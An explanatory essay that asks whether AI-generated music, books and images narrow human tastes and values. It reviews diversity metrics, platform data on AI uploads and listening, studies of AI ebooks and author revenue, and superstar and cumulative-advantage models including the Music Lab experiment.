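# Whether AI-dominated cultural production narrows the range of human values and tastes

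## What would count as narrower values and tastes

Cultural homogenisation is the process by which works, tastes or values become more alike across a population. People worried about it long before AI, and a generation ago they usually blamed globalisation. Canada made radio stations give part of their airtime to Canadian music, France spent about $3 billion a year on culture, and South Korea and Brazil set quotas for domestic films in their cinemas, as the economist Tyler Cowen recounts in *The Fate of Culture*.

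The newer worry concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, music or video. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose influence over society, contrasts AI with the printing press and the video camera. Those inventions changed how culture spread, but people still had to make it and pass it on. AI could eventually take over every role human thinking plays in culture.

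Jill Walker Rettberg's *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a concrete example of the worry. Almost everyone who grew up in Norway or Denmark after 1955 knows a children's story about Cardamom Town, where three thieves are caught, the townsfolk rehabilitate them, and they later save the town from a fire. Rettberg connects the story to the Norwegian justice system's preference for rehabilitation over punishment, and fears that chatbots will displace such stories with American ones. No measurement supports this fear, and much more would have to happen before a change in the stories children hear changed Norwegians' views on prisons.

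### The five links

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Displacement: AI-made works take output, audience or income away from human creators.
2. Concentration: a few works or creators take most of the attention.
3. Recommendation: software steers people's choices, and steers many people the same way.
4. Similarity: the works on offer resemble one another.
5. Influence: exposure to those works changes what people like and, beyond that, what they think is right.

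The argument requires all five links to hold, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. As an illustration, if each link had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would have about a one-in-three chance of holding. Strong evidence for displacement doesn't make up for weak evidence for influence. Some links can also do harm alone. For example, songs could grow more alike even if every human songwriter stayed in work, but that would be a smaller worry than the one about human values.

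In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues treat culture as an evolving system. They distinguish variation (which cultural traits exist), transmission (how traits pass between people) and selection (which traits spread), and argue that intelligent machines now affect all three. They leave open whether machines that create will help people explore or crowd them out.

A generative model learns statistical patterns from a large collection of existing works and uses them to produce new ones; the language models behind chatbots learn to predict how an unfinished text continues. A recommender system selects and orders works for each user. One common method, collaborative filtering, finds people whose past choices overlap and offers one of them what another liked. Preference-based alignment is further training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs people judge to be better.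 *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which developers encode people's preferences in a reward model that scores outputs, then adjust the main model to score highly. If AI-made culture has already shaped those preferences, it also influences how later models are trained, creating a feedback loop.

### Tastes, values and preferences

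Tastes are the genres, styles and kinds of story that people like in cultural works. Values are what people consider important or right, for instance about family, religion, authority or tolerance. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that apply across actions and situations and serve as standards for judging people and events. The belief that the young should defer to the old is a standard of this kind, unlike a liking for saxophones.

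Preferences are rankings that people reveal by choosing or rating. They are much easier to collect than tastes or values, but harder to interpret. A listener may skip a song because they dislike the style, or because a child is asleep in the car. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a record of choices mixes values with impulse purchases, social pressure, addictions and passing fads, with no way to separate them. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a milder view. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences do carry information about values, as a proxy. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values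 and used preferences as a stand-in.

Different claims about narrowing need different evidence. Researchers can use streaming logs to show that people's choices have converged, but to show that their tastes have converged, they would also want to know what people would choose from a different set of options. Claims about values need other evidence, such as questionnaires about right and wrong, or observations of how people behave when following a principle means giving something up.

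Musical taste predicts a person's moral values only weakly. *Soundscapes of morality* (Preniqi, Kalimeri and Saitis, 2023) tested the link in 1,480 users of a survey application that ran mainly in Italy. The participants had filled in a standard questionnaire on moral foundations, which scores how much a person cares about values such as fairness, loyalty and authority, and had shared the musicians they liked on Facebook. The researchers took each musician's five most popular songs, extracted features of the lyrics and sound, and trained models to predict the moral scores. The correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.13 for fairness to 0.33 for a combined scale of loyalty, authority and purity. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions account for roughly 2 to 11 per cent of the variation between people. A baseline built from age, gender and crude facts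 about the likes already reached a correlation of 0.21 on the combined scale.

The study probably understates the link somewhat, since liking a musician's page is a rough measure of taste. But *The role of moral reasoning & personality in explaining lyrical preferences* found a similarly weak link among listeners of a single genre, metal. The largest correlation between any lyrical preference and any moral foundation was 0.32, between liking lyrics about human experience and caring about harm. A population could therefore come to listen to a much narrower or wider range of music without a similar change in the range of its moral views. These are also only correlations, so they don't show whether changing what someone listens to would change their morals at all.

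Values and tastes can't be separated cleanly. Tastes sometimes go with politics, as in the "latte liberal" stereotype that Jansson (2026) mentions in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, and changing a taste that marks membership in a group may affect the group. Stories also have moral content that a chord sequence lacks. Cardamom Town, for example, shows a way of treating thieves. If AI-made culture does narrow values, it is more likely to do so through fiction and film than through background music.

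### Whose variety?

"Diversity" also has several meanings. *Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003), a reader's response to Cowen's book on globalisation, called his argument attractive but only half convincing, partly because the book never defined cultural diversity.

Supply diversity is how varied the available works are. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. Aggregate diversity is how evenly a whole population's consumption is spread over different works. Difference between persons is how much one person's consumption differs from another's. These can change independently.

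If one listener hears only jazz and another only metal, and after a year with the same streaming service both listen to half jazz and half metal, each has become more varied. Their combined listening is still half jazz and half metal, but the two no longer differ from each other.

Ecologists sample plots of a forest and split its total diversity into the average diversity within a plot multiplied by the diversity between plots, a method van Dam (2019) sets out in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*. If we treat listeners as the plots, total diversity before the change is 1 × 2 = 2, because each of the two listeners hears one genre and the genres differ. Afterwards it is 2 × 1 = 2, because both listeners hear the same two genres. The total stays the same even though the difference between the listeners has disappeared.

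*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) makes the same separation for recommender systems. It places genres along a line, takes each user's average position, and calls the variance of those averages inter-user diversity. Intra-user diversity is the spread of genres within one user's consumption, averaged over users. If jazz sits at 0 and metal at 1, the two listeners' inter-user diversity falls from 0.25 to 0, while their intra-user diversity rises from 0 to 0.25. One weakness of using averages is that they don't distinguish someone who listens only to jazz-metal fusion, at 0.5, from someone who alternates between jazz and metal.

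Whether the listeners have gained or lost depends on which of these quantities one cares about. Cowen based his defence of globalisation on this distinction. When one society sells a new kind of art to another, the buyers have more to choose from and the two societies become more alike. He also counts diversity over time, which a culture kept unchanged at its supposed best would lack. His argument works well for trade, where the imported works already differ from the local ones. It would apply to AI-made culture only if the new works added something that people did not already have. The gain in variety for individuals can also be superficial. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) gives the case of a system that recommends the same highly varied set to everybody.

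### Putting numbers on it

*Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (Ramaciotti Morales, Lamarche-Perrin and colleagues, 2020) breaks diversity into variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly things are spread over them) and disparity (how different the types are). No common index captures all three well, which is one reason studies of the same market can disagree.

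The Gini coefficient measures balance. For $n$ works with audience shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it adds up the gaps between every pair of shares:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|p_i - p_j|$$

It is zero when all works have the same audience and comes close to one when a single work out of many takes everything.

The effective number of types is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

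The sum in the denominator is the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same work. An effective number of 3 means attention is as concentrated as if it were split evenly among three works.

Suppose five works have audience shares of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. The squares of the shares add up to 0.275, and dividing one by that sum gives an effective number of about 3.6 works. If the shares later become 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 per cent, the sum rises to 0.415 and the effective number falls to about 2.4. If the catalogue then doubles with five new works that nobody plays, the effective number stays the same.

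| Audience shares (per cent) | Gini coefficient | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 25, 20, 10, 5 | 0.34 | 3.6 |
| 60, 20, 10, 6, 4 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| 60, 20, 10, 6, 4, and five works with no audience | 0.75 | 2.4 |

In the bottom row, supply has doubled but listeners' behavior hasn't changed. The effective number stays the same, while the Gini coefficient rises sharply. Adding a large number of unheard AI tracks would therefore make a streaming service look far more unequal by the Gini coefficient, even if people listened to exactly what they did before.

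The effective number also has limitations. Squaring gives small shares very little weight. If the smallest work in the example disappeared and its 4 per cent went to the next smallest, the effective number would fall only from 2.41 to 2.38, although a fifth of the works that anyone listened to would be gone. For a minority language or a local style, that may be the loss that matters most. Neither index depends on which works hold which shares. If AI-made songs replaced all five human ones and kept their audiences, both numbers would stay the same, so displacement needs separate evidence. Nor would either index show that the five works were near copies of each other.

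Researchers measure collective diversity, or how much works by different people differ from one another, using average pairwise distance. They measure how far apart each pair of texts in a collection is and average the results. Collective diversity is separate from how original each work is. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) also distinguishes the creativity of a single product from the diversity of many.

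The measured distance between texts depends on how similarity is defined, however. Usually a model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar content close together. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of online music listening, warns that any such map rests on strong assumptions about what similarity is. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) points out that a model can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially the same meaning every time, so its texts would look varied if measured by word choice but not if measured by meaning.

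An average over pairs can also hide how the works are alike. In an example adapted from van Dam, two collections each contain three stories with three motifs per story. In the first collection, all three stories share one motif, a dying father. In the second, each pair of stories shares a different motif. Any two stories from the same collection share one of their five distinct motifs, so the average distance is the same for both collections, even though only the first has a motif that appears in every story.

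### Whether narrowing is bad

One reason to care about diversity is autonomy, since people choose their own way of life more fully when they can see several. Cowen counts release from "the tyranny of place" among globalisation's great benefits. Another reason is experimentation. Cultural selection needs variation, so a society that has stopped producing odd songs and unpopular ideas has less to draw on when circumstances change. Minority cultures have the most direct stake. Rios-Sialer argues that generative models amplify what is already dominant in their training data and can erase the patterns of groups that were barely represented in it.

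More diversity is not always better. Cowen observes that the world of 1450 was very diverse, but in a way that did most of its inhabitants no good. He also notes that some small cultures are distinctive because they have little internal variety, which leaves their members with fewer choices. Some narrowing of values is plainly welcome. When societies that had accepted slavery came to reject it, the range of respectable opinion shrank. Edelman and colleagues use this case to argue against preference-based models of value, which cannot distinguish moral progress from an arbitrary shift in what people want. A measure of the effective number of moral views would have the same defect, because it would fall as much when a cruel norm died out as when a harmless tradition did.

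Edelman and colleagues would instead ask whether people reconsidered what matters and reached a view they would endorse on reflection, or drifted under pressure or manipulation. Sahoo (2026) sees a difficulty with this in *Memetic Capture*, because culture forms the standards by which people judge it. A population shaped by AI might therefore feel no loss and endorse the result. This is a good reason not to treat contentment as proof that nothing is wrong. Taken further, though, the argument becomes impossible to test, because any amount of satisfaction could count as a symptom. It would also apply to every culture, since nobody forms values outside one. A more workable test is whether people encountered the alternatives and rejected them, or never encountered them.

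## How much culture AI makes and whether it displaces human creators

AI makes a large share of the songs and books now coming out, but a much smaller share of what people listen to and read. The share people listen to and read matters more for the argument about narrowing, because a track that nobody plays can't change anyone's taste. Displacement can affect human creators' output, audience and income separately. For example, a novelist may publish as many books as before but earn less from each.

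### Music

The French streaming service Deezer detects fully AI-generated tracks by traces the generating models leave in the audio. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports the company's figures for October 2026. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 such tracks every day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, but they account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

Few of those streams come from people who want to hear the music. Streaming services pay artists from a shared royalty pool, so a fraudster can upload thousands of tracks, have bots play them and collect part of the pool. Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of the 2025 streams of fully AI-generated tracks to be fraudulent, and it refuses to pay for those. Across its whole catalogue the rate was 8 per cent, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). If the 85 per cent rate still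 holds, genuine listening to AI music makes up only about 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all Deezer streams.

Apple Music has a similar gap. Oliver Schusser, one of its vice-presidents, said in an April 2026 interview that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were entirely AI-made but drew less than 0.5 per cent of listening (reported in AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*).

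These comparisons may understate how popular AI music is. They compare AI's share of new tracks with its share of all listening, much of which goes to recordings that are years or decades old. Most new songs by humans presumably get few plays too. A fairer measure would be AI's share of plays among tracks uploaded in the same month. The figures also cover only fully generated tracks, so a singer who uses AI for the backing or the lyrics counts as human.

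So far AI tracks seem to have added to human ones rather than replaced them. Deezer (2025) reported more than 50,000 AI tracks a day in November of that year, about 34 per cent of deliveries. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) put the number at almost 75,000 by April. Subtracting the AI tracks from the totals leaves roughly 97,000 other tracks a day in November and 95,000 in April, so other uploads barely changed while AI uploads grew by half. These estimates are rough, and they don't show whether the same musicians are still uploading or what they earn.

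### Labels, filters and what listeners want

Deezer credits its own policy for the small audience for AI music. It labels the AI tracks it detects, and since 2025 it has kept them out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. By August 2026 this applied to more than 42 million tracks. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI tracks that fraudsters use or that nobody has streamed for six months. It plans to let users hide AI music from search results before the end of the year.

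If Deezer is right, AI music's 1 to 3 per cent share of listening on its service reflects what the service recommends more than what listeners like, and a change of policy could raise it quickly. Apple's figures count somewhat against this explanation. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) describes Apple as working mostly through distributors, who must tag AI content before it enters the catalogue, yet AI music's share of listening on Apple's service is at least as low as on Deezer. The comparison is imperfect because Apple also has detection software and may use it in ways it hasn't described.

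In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles that don't represent a real person, and said it would leave these artists out of recommendations by default. Spotify said the badge is "not about how the music was made" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*, 2026), so a real person could release generated songs under their own name without getting one. Spotify has other measures against bulk uploads. It removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in the year to September 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge*. In 2026 it kept another 50 million out of recommendations. Houghton says Spotify identifies these partly by how often listeners skip them.

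Other services require suppliers to label AI music or refuse to pay for it. Apple told its suppliers in August 2026 that they must tag anything in which AI created "a material portion", and it will show listeners a "Made With AI" label (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). Tidal pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks. The record industry has proposed separate marks for AI-generated and AI-assisted songs, which Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* compares to the labels for explicit lyrics.

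AI music can find an audience when nobody has labelled it. An artist called Sienna Rose released ten albums between September and December 2025 and had three songs on Spotify's Viral 50 chart before people began asking whether she was AI, according to Consequence's *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge*. This is a single case, but it shows listeners don't reliably reject such songs when they hear them.

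In October 2025, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer. Participants heard two AI songs and one human one, and 97 per cent failed to tell which were which. Someone who tossed a coin for each song would get all three right 12.5 per cent of the time, so a success rate of 3 per cent is well below chance. Either these particular songs misled people or the scoring was unusually strict. The result supports the claim that good AI songs can pass for human, but it doesn't show how often AI music in general does.

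In the same survey, 80 per cent wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music. Among streaming users, 73 per cent wanted to know when a service was recommending it, but only 45 per cent wanted to filter it out. Many people who want to know about AI music therefore wouldn't necessarily avoid it. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it an interest in showing that people want labels and need help identifying AI music. Listeners' behaviour once they have a working filter will be better evidence than their survey answers.

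### Books

Researchers have tested AI's effects more closely in books, where they can compare AI-made and human-made titles from the same month and category. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted about ten million new English-language ebooks on Amazon from 2020 to 2025. They drew a random sample of more than 330,000 titles and ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of these through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They classed a book as AI if the detector found its preview less than fully human. They measured readership by the number of customer ratings, which closely tracks sales, and adjusted it for how long each book had been available.

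Book releases stood at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. The detector found almost no AI before 2023, but the AI share then rose to 30 per cent during 2023, 45 per cent during 2024 and more than 60 per cent during 2025. The 2025 share is close to the 67 per cent expected if human authors had kept publishing 100,000 books a month and AI had supplied the other 200,000.

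Releases grew far more for books that people consult for information than for literary novels. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, monthly releases grew ninefold in travel and fivefold in self-help, but only 1.3-fold in literature and fiction.

Most of the AI books had hardly any readers. Within the same category and month of release, AI books received 61 per cent fewer ratings than human ones, and their average star rating was about 0.2 lower. A modest share did find an audience, and Reimers and Waldfogel estimated what those books were worth to readers.

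The quantity they estimated is consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from a purchase beyond the price they pay. In their model it is proportional to

$$\ln\left[1+\left(\sum_{j} e^{\delta_j/(1-\sigma)}\right)^{1-\sigma}\right]$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the average appeal of book $j$, which the economists infer from its readership, and $\sigma$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely books substitute for one another. The higher $\sigma$ is, the more a new book draws its readers from other books rather than from people who would otherwise have bought nothing. Reimers and Waldfogel calculated the surplus from each year's releases with and without the AI books. Using an estimate of $\sigma$ from their earlier work, 0.443, they found that AI books raised the surplus by 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure would be 9.8 per cent if $\sigma$ were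 0.25 and 3.2 per cent if it were 0.75.

A gain of about 7 per cent is small for a tripling of releases. It also applies only to books released in 2025, so it would be smaller as a share of everything a reader could choose, including older books. The calculation takes the human-written books as given, so if competition from AI stopped some authors from writing, it does not count the value of the books they would have written.

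### Who uses AI, and whether authors stopped writing

AI books do poorly partly because less successful authors are more likely to use AI. To separate the effect of AI from differences among authors, Reimers and Waldfogel collected every book published from 2008 to 2025 in eight small subcategories, such as romantasy and sports biography, about 480,000 titles in all. They ran the detector on recent books by more than 6,000 of the authors. Over 40 per cent of the books by authors who had first published after 2022 contained AI-generated text, against about 10 per cent for authors with earlier books. Among the established authors, those whose earlier books had sold well used AI least.

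In 2023, AI books in these subcategories received about 89 per cent fewer ratings than human ones. Most of that gap came from differences between the authors who used AI and those who didn't, because the gap between AI and non-AI books by the same author was only about 35 per cent. Both gaps shrank by 2025. The economists attributed the improvement to better models, because authors who had already published several AI books did not do statistically significantly better with the next one.

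The economists then looked for displacement among authors who had debuted between 2010 and 2022. Because authors' output changes with time since their first book, they compared how much these authors published in each period with what their career stage would predict. This adjusted output was flat from 2020 to the middle of 2023, and from 2024 it rose above its earlier level.

This is good evidence against a collapse in established authors' output. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect on them, because the test has no comparison group of authors unaffected by AI. Established authors might have published even more without AI. Some of the extra books may also contain AI-generated text, since the test counts all of an author's releases, including any written with AI. The test also doesn't measure authors' income.

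### Falling revenue per book

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines sales and revenue for 14,419 self-published genre novels, mostly romance, fantasy and crime, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. A large publisher supplied daily sales through June 2026. The researchers ran the full texts through a newer version of the same detector and counted a book as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than a quarter of it. The sales and revenue figures below cover pre-orders and the first 90 days after release.

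| AI text in the book | Share of books (%) | Share of sales (%) | Share of revenue (%) | Share of the top 5% by early sales (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 73 |
| Up to a quarter | 17.1 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 17 |
| More than a quarter | 20.0 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 10 |

The AI-heavy books sell worse than the others, as Reimers and Waldfogel also found, but the gap is smaller than one would expect from the music figures. One reason is that Chakrabarty and colleagues left out titles that had never ranked in Amazon's top 1.5 million by sales. This removed many books with almost no sales, probably including many AI books.

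The most successful AI-heavy book sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000, and one author's eight AI-heavy titles brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's cut. Other authors rely on volume. A writer known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or some 250 per novel. But of the 824 authors whom the researchers could follow after their first AI-heavy book, only 311 went on to publish more per month than before.

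By the second quarter of 2026, AI-heavy books made up about 20 per cent of sales in the sample, up from almost nothing in early 2023. The figure doesn't apply to the whole market for novels, because the sample has almost no books from traditional publishers and none from before 2023, nearly all of which would have been written by humans.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that from the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the catalogue of released books grew 38.3-fold and the number of books that sold in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. They interpret this as dilution, meaning that revenue is growing more slowly than the number of books sharing it.

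Much of this growth would have happened without AI. The sample starts empty in January 2023 and no book leaves the catalogue, so even if releases were steady, the catalogue would be 13 times as large after 13 quarters as after one. Revenue would also grow more slowly than the catalogue, because books tend to sell best when they are new.

Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. Revenue in the first quarter is $100,000. By the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 books are on sale and revenue is $220,000, with $100,000 from the 100 new books and $120,000 from the 1,200 older ones. The number of books has grown 13-fold and revenue 2.2-fold, so quarterly revenue per book has dropped from $1,000 to $169, even though a new book still earns its author as much as one did at the start.

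The catalogue grew about three times as much as the 13-fold growth that would have occurred if quarterly releases had stayed at their early 2023 level, so releases must have averaged about three times that level. This average looks high compared with Reimers and Waldfogel's counts, in which releases grew 3.1-fold in romance, 2.9-fold in mysteries and thrillers and 2.5-fold in science fiction and fantasy between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025. An average over the whole period would normally be lower than the peak. Self-published books may have grown faster than other books, or the researchers' sampling method may have added to the measured growth.

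Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem with a better measure, which compares books' earnings over the same launch window, up to 90 days after release, by release year. Among books that sold at least one copy, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it was lower in seven of eight, so the overall decline was not only due to weak AI books pulling down the average. Reimers and Waldfogel's finding about who adopts AI makes the decline among books without AI text harder to dismiss, because weaker authors switching to AI would have raised the average for the remaining authors.

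It is less certain that AI caused the fall. The best evidence that it did is that revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35 per cent in the exception, fantasy, supernatural and horror novels, where AI arrived latest and was least common. Science fiction also fits, because revenue per book fell for books without AI text while rising slightly overall. But the comparison covers only eight genres, which differ in many ways besides AI. Revenue per book also rose for both human and AI books in 2024, when AI was already spreading, and a steady loss caused by AI would not produce that rise.

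The researchers also report that books with no AI text held 88 per cent of the top 25 places in a genre when AI-heavy books were rare, and about 63 per cent when they were most common. Some of that drop would happen even if readers chose at random, because AI-heavy books would take more places as their numbers grew. The top 25 lists rank books within the sample and are not Amazon's own bestseller lists.

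### Publishing more and earning less

The two studies of books can both be right, because an author can publish more and still earn less. Suppose an author used to publish two novels a year and earned $5,000 from each, or $10,000 in total. If the author now publishes three and earns $3,000 from each, output is up by half and income is down by a tenth. Falling revenue per book can also increase output, if authors write faster to make up the loss.

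Subscriptions make displacement more likely. Readers of Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook subscription service, pay a flat fee to borrow from a shared catalogue, where AI novels compete with human novels for the same borrowings. Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than AI-heavy books, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles belonged to Kindle Unlimited. The researchers don't treat this as proof that the subscription causes the difference, but it is consistent with that competition.

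Reimers and Waldfogel found that the readership of human-written books stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of audience. But they measured ratings across every category on Amazon, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue in self-published genre fiction, where authors are probably most exposed. Authors could also keep their readers and still lose revenue if they had to cut prices. Comparing the same authors' earnings before and after 2022 would do more to resolve the disagreement than either study can.

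### Images

Researchers have found clearer signs of displacement in images. Reimers and Waldfogel contrast their result for authors with earlier work on visual art. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that companies buy for adverts and websites. They found that generative AI brought in more sellers and more variety but sharply displaced images that people had made without it. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found that established artists on Pixiv, a website for anime- and manga-style art, produced less after text-to-image generators appeared.

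In stock images, then, displacement went with a wider choice for buyers, at least by the measure of variety that Goldberg and Lam used.

Human output can also fall for reasons other than competition. Peukert and colleagues (2024) found that creators of stock images cut back when they learned that their pictures were being used to train AI. They might have done so even without competition from AI images. Other creators may keep working but take less care. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025), creators who faced competition from AI let the quality of their work drop, which would not show up in a count of finished works.

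### Pay

The most widely quoted figure on creators' pay is a forecast from CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. They estimated that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. Deezer, which cites the figure in its press releases, took part in the study.

Current streaming data are nowhere near that. When royalties are divided by streams, tracks with half a per cent of the paid streams receive about half a per cent of the money, and genuine plays of AI tracks on Deezer are at or below that level. Deezer calls the effect on human artists' royalties minimal. Musicians' losses could still grow if services began recommending AI tracks or if their fraud detection fell behind.

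Streaming data would also not show the losses of a composer whose advertising clients now generate their own music. Such music is more like stock images than songs by a favourite band. An illustrator's lost commission may also go unrecorded, because the client's new picture may never appear in a marketplace that researchers can count. Evidence from public platforms therefore probably understates losses among creators who work to order.

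### Why images and novels differ

The difference may arise because some buyers care more than others about who made the work. A company that needs a picture of two people shaking hands will take any picture that fits, so a cheap substitute quickly takes a sale from someone else. Readers and listeners often follow particular authors and musicians, and a new name has to win them over first. If so, the most exposed novelists are those whose readers want a kind of story more than a particular writer, which fits Chakrabarty and colleagues' finding that revenue fell in self-published genre fiction. Rare phrases that also appear in earlier books covered 41.6 per cent of the text of the best-selling AI-heavy books there, against 37.2 per cent for human bestsellers. That doesn't establish copying, but it fits the idea that the AI-heavy books succeed by offering readers something familiar.

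Platforms' rules also matter. Deezer and Spotify restrict AI music, while Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated content but doesn't tell readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that this lack of disclosure may help AI books compete, though they have no data to test it. If they are right, telling readers which novels are AI-made would reduce AI's share of book sales.

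## Why a few works take most of the audience, and how cheap AI production changes that

Most songs, books and films fail, and a few succeed enormously. Major record labels lose money on an estimated 90 per cent of the artists they sign, as Salganik and Watts note in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009). Small differences in quality or early luck can produce very large differences in audience, which economists call the superstar effect. They disagree about its cause. The cause matters for AI because a star who leads on quality can lose her audience to something better, while one who leads because everyone already knows her may lose few listeners even if AI produces many good, cheap songs.

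### Talent or luck

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that a few performers take most of the audience because they are more talented. A singer in a concert hall can reach a few thousand people, but a recording can reach everyone at almost no extra cost. Listeners also don't accept several mediocre songs as a substitute for one excellent song. Suppose a million people each buy one recording, all recordings cost the same, and everyone agrees that one singer is 5 per cent better than the next best. That singer would sell all million copies. Real tastes differ, so the runner-up keeps some listeners, but income still rises much faster than talent.

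The economist Moshe Adler thinks price competition undermines this explanation. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler 2005) adapts an example from Lex Borghans and Loek Groot in which two buyers each value one artist's work at $1 and a better artist's work at $2. If each artist can serve only one buyer, the better one earns $2. Once copying is free, she can serve both buyers, but if she charged $1.50, her rival could offer them a better deal at 25 cents. She can't charge more than $1, so she earns $2 from two buyers, the same as she earned from one.

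In the theory Adler first published in 1985, audiences stay loyal to artists because other people follow them too. The more someone knows about an artist's work, the more they enjoy it. They learn by listening, by talking with friends and by reading about the artist, and the last two are easier when the artist is famous. People therefore gain from choosing what others choose, and a star can emerge from a group of equally talented artists through luck or publicity. Listeners then know the star's work best, enjoy it most and conclude that the star was the most talented from the start.

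In Rosen's model, a newcomer as good as the star can take her audience by charging slightly less. Adler's model predicts that a low price won't win them over, because they would have nobody to talk to about the newcomer's music. If Adler is right, AI songs as good as a star's would threaten unknown musicians much more than the star. Streaming protects her further, since subscribers pay nothing extra for any track and AI producers therefore can't attract them by charging less.

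### How an early lead grows

Cumulative advantage means that popular things become more popular because they are already popular. Salganik and Watts give two reasons why people copy one another's cultural choices. The first, which is Adler's, is that people like to have works in common. The second is that nobody can sample everything, so people use popularity as a clue to quality. AI strengthens the second reason by adding works that nobody has time to sample.

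An urn model shows how luck alone can make one of two equally good songs more popular. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, one for each song. Each download is a random draw, after which the ball goes back with another of the same colour, making that song more likely to be downloaded next. If the first draw is red, the chance that the second is red rises from a half to two-thirds.

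After 100 draws, every split of downloads between the two songs, from 0–100 to 100–0, is equally likely, so in more than a fifth of runs one song ends with at least 90 downloads. The shares settle as the urn fills, because each new ball changes them less, but the level they settle at differs from run to run.

With $S$ songs, $a$ starting balls for each song and $d_i$ downloads of song $i$ so far, the chance that the next download goes to song $i$ is

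$$\frac{a+d_i}{Sa+\sum_j d_j}$$

Early luck matters less when each song starts with more balls. For 48 songs with one ball each, the Gini coefficient settles at about 0.49 on average. With ten balls each, it settles at about 0.17, because the first few downloads hardly change the odds.

### The Music Lab experiment

Nobody can rerun history to see whether Harry Potter would succeed again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts approximated such a test with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, many recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

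The website assigned people at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, they saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social condition, they also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The social condition was split into eight separate worlds, each starting with zero downloads, and participants saw only the counts from their own world. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order on a grid, and then with the songs in the social worlds listed from most to least popular.

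People were more likely to listen to songs with high counts. In the first experiment, participants in the social worlds had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7 per cent chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the second, the figures were almost 50 per cent and about 5 per cent.

Downloads were more unequal in every social world than in the independent one. The social worlds' Gini coefficients ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. The independent world's coefficient in the second experiment was 0.19. The second range is close to what the urn with one starting ball per song produces by luck alone. This match doesn't show that luck explained all the inequality, because the songs differed in appeal and a different urn would have given a different number.

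The hits also differed across the eight worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any result. Unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher in the second experiment than in the first, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

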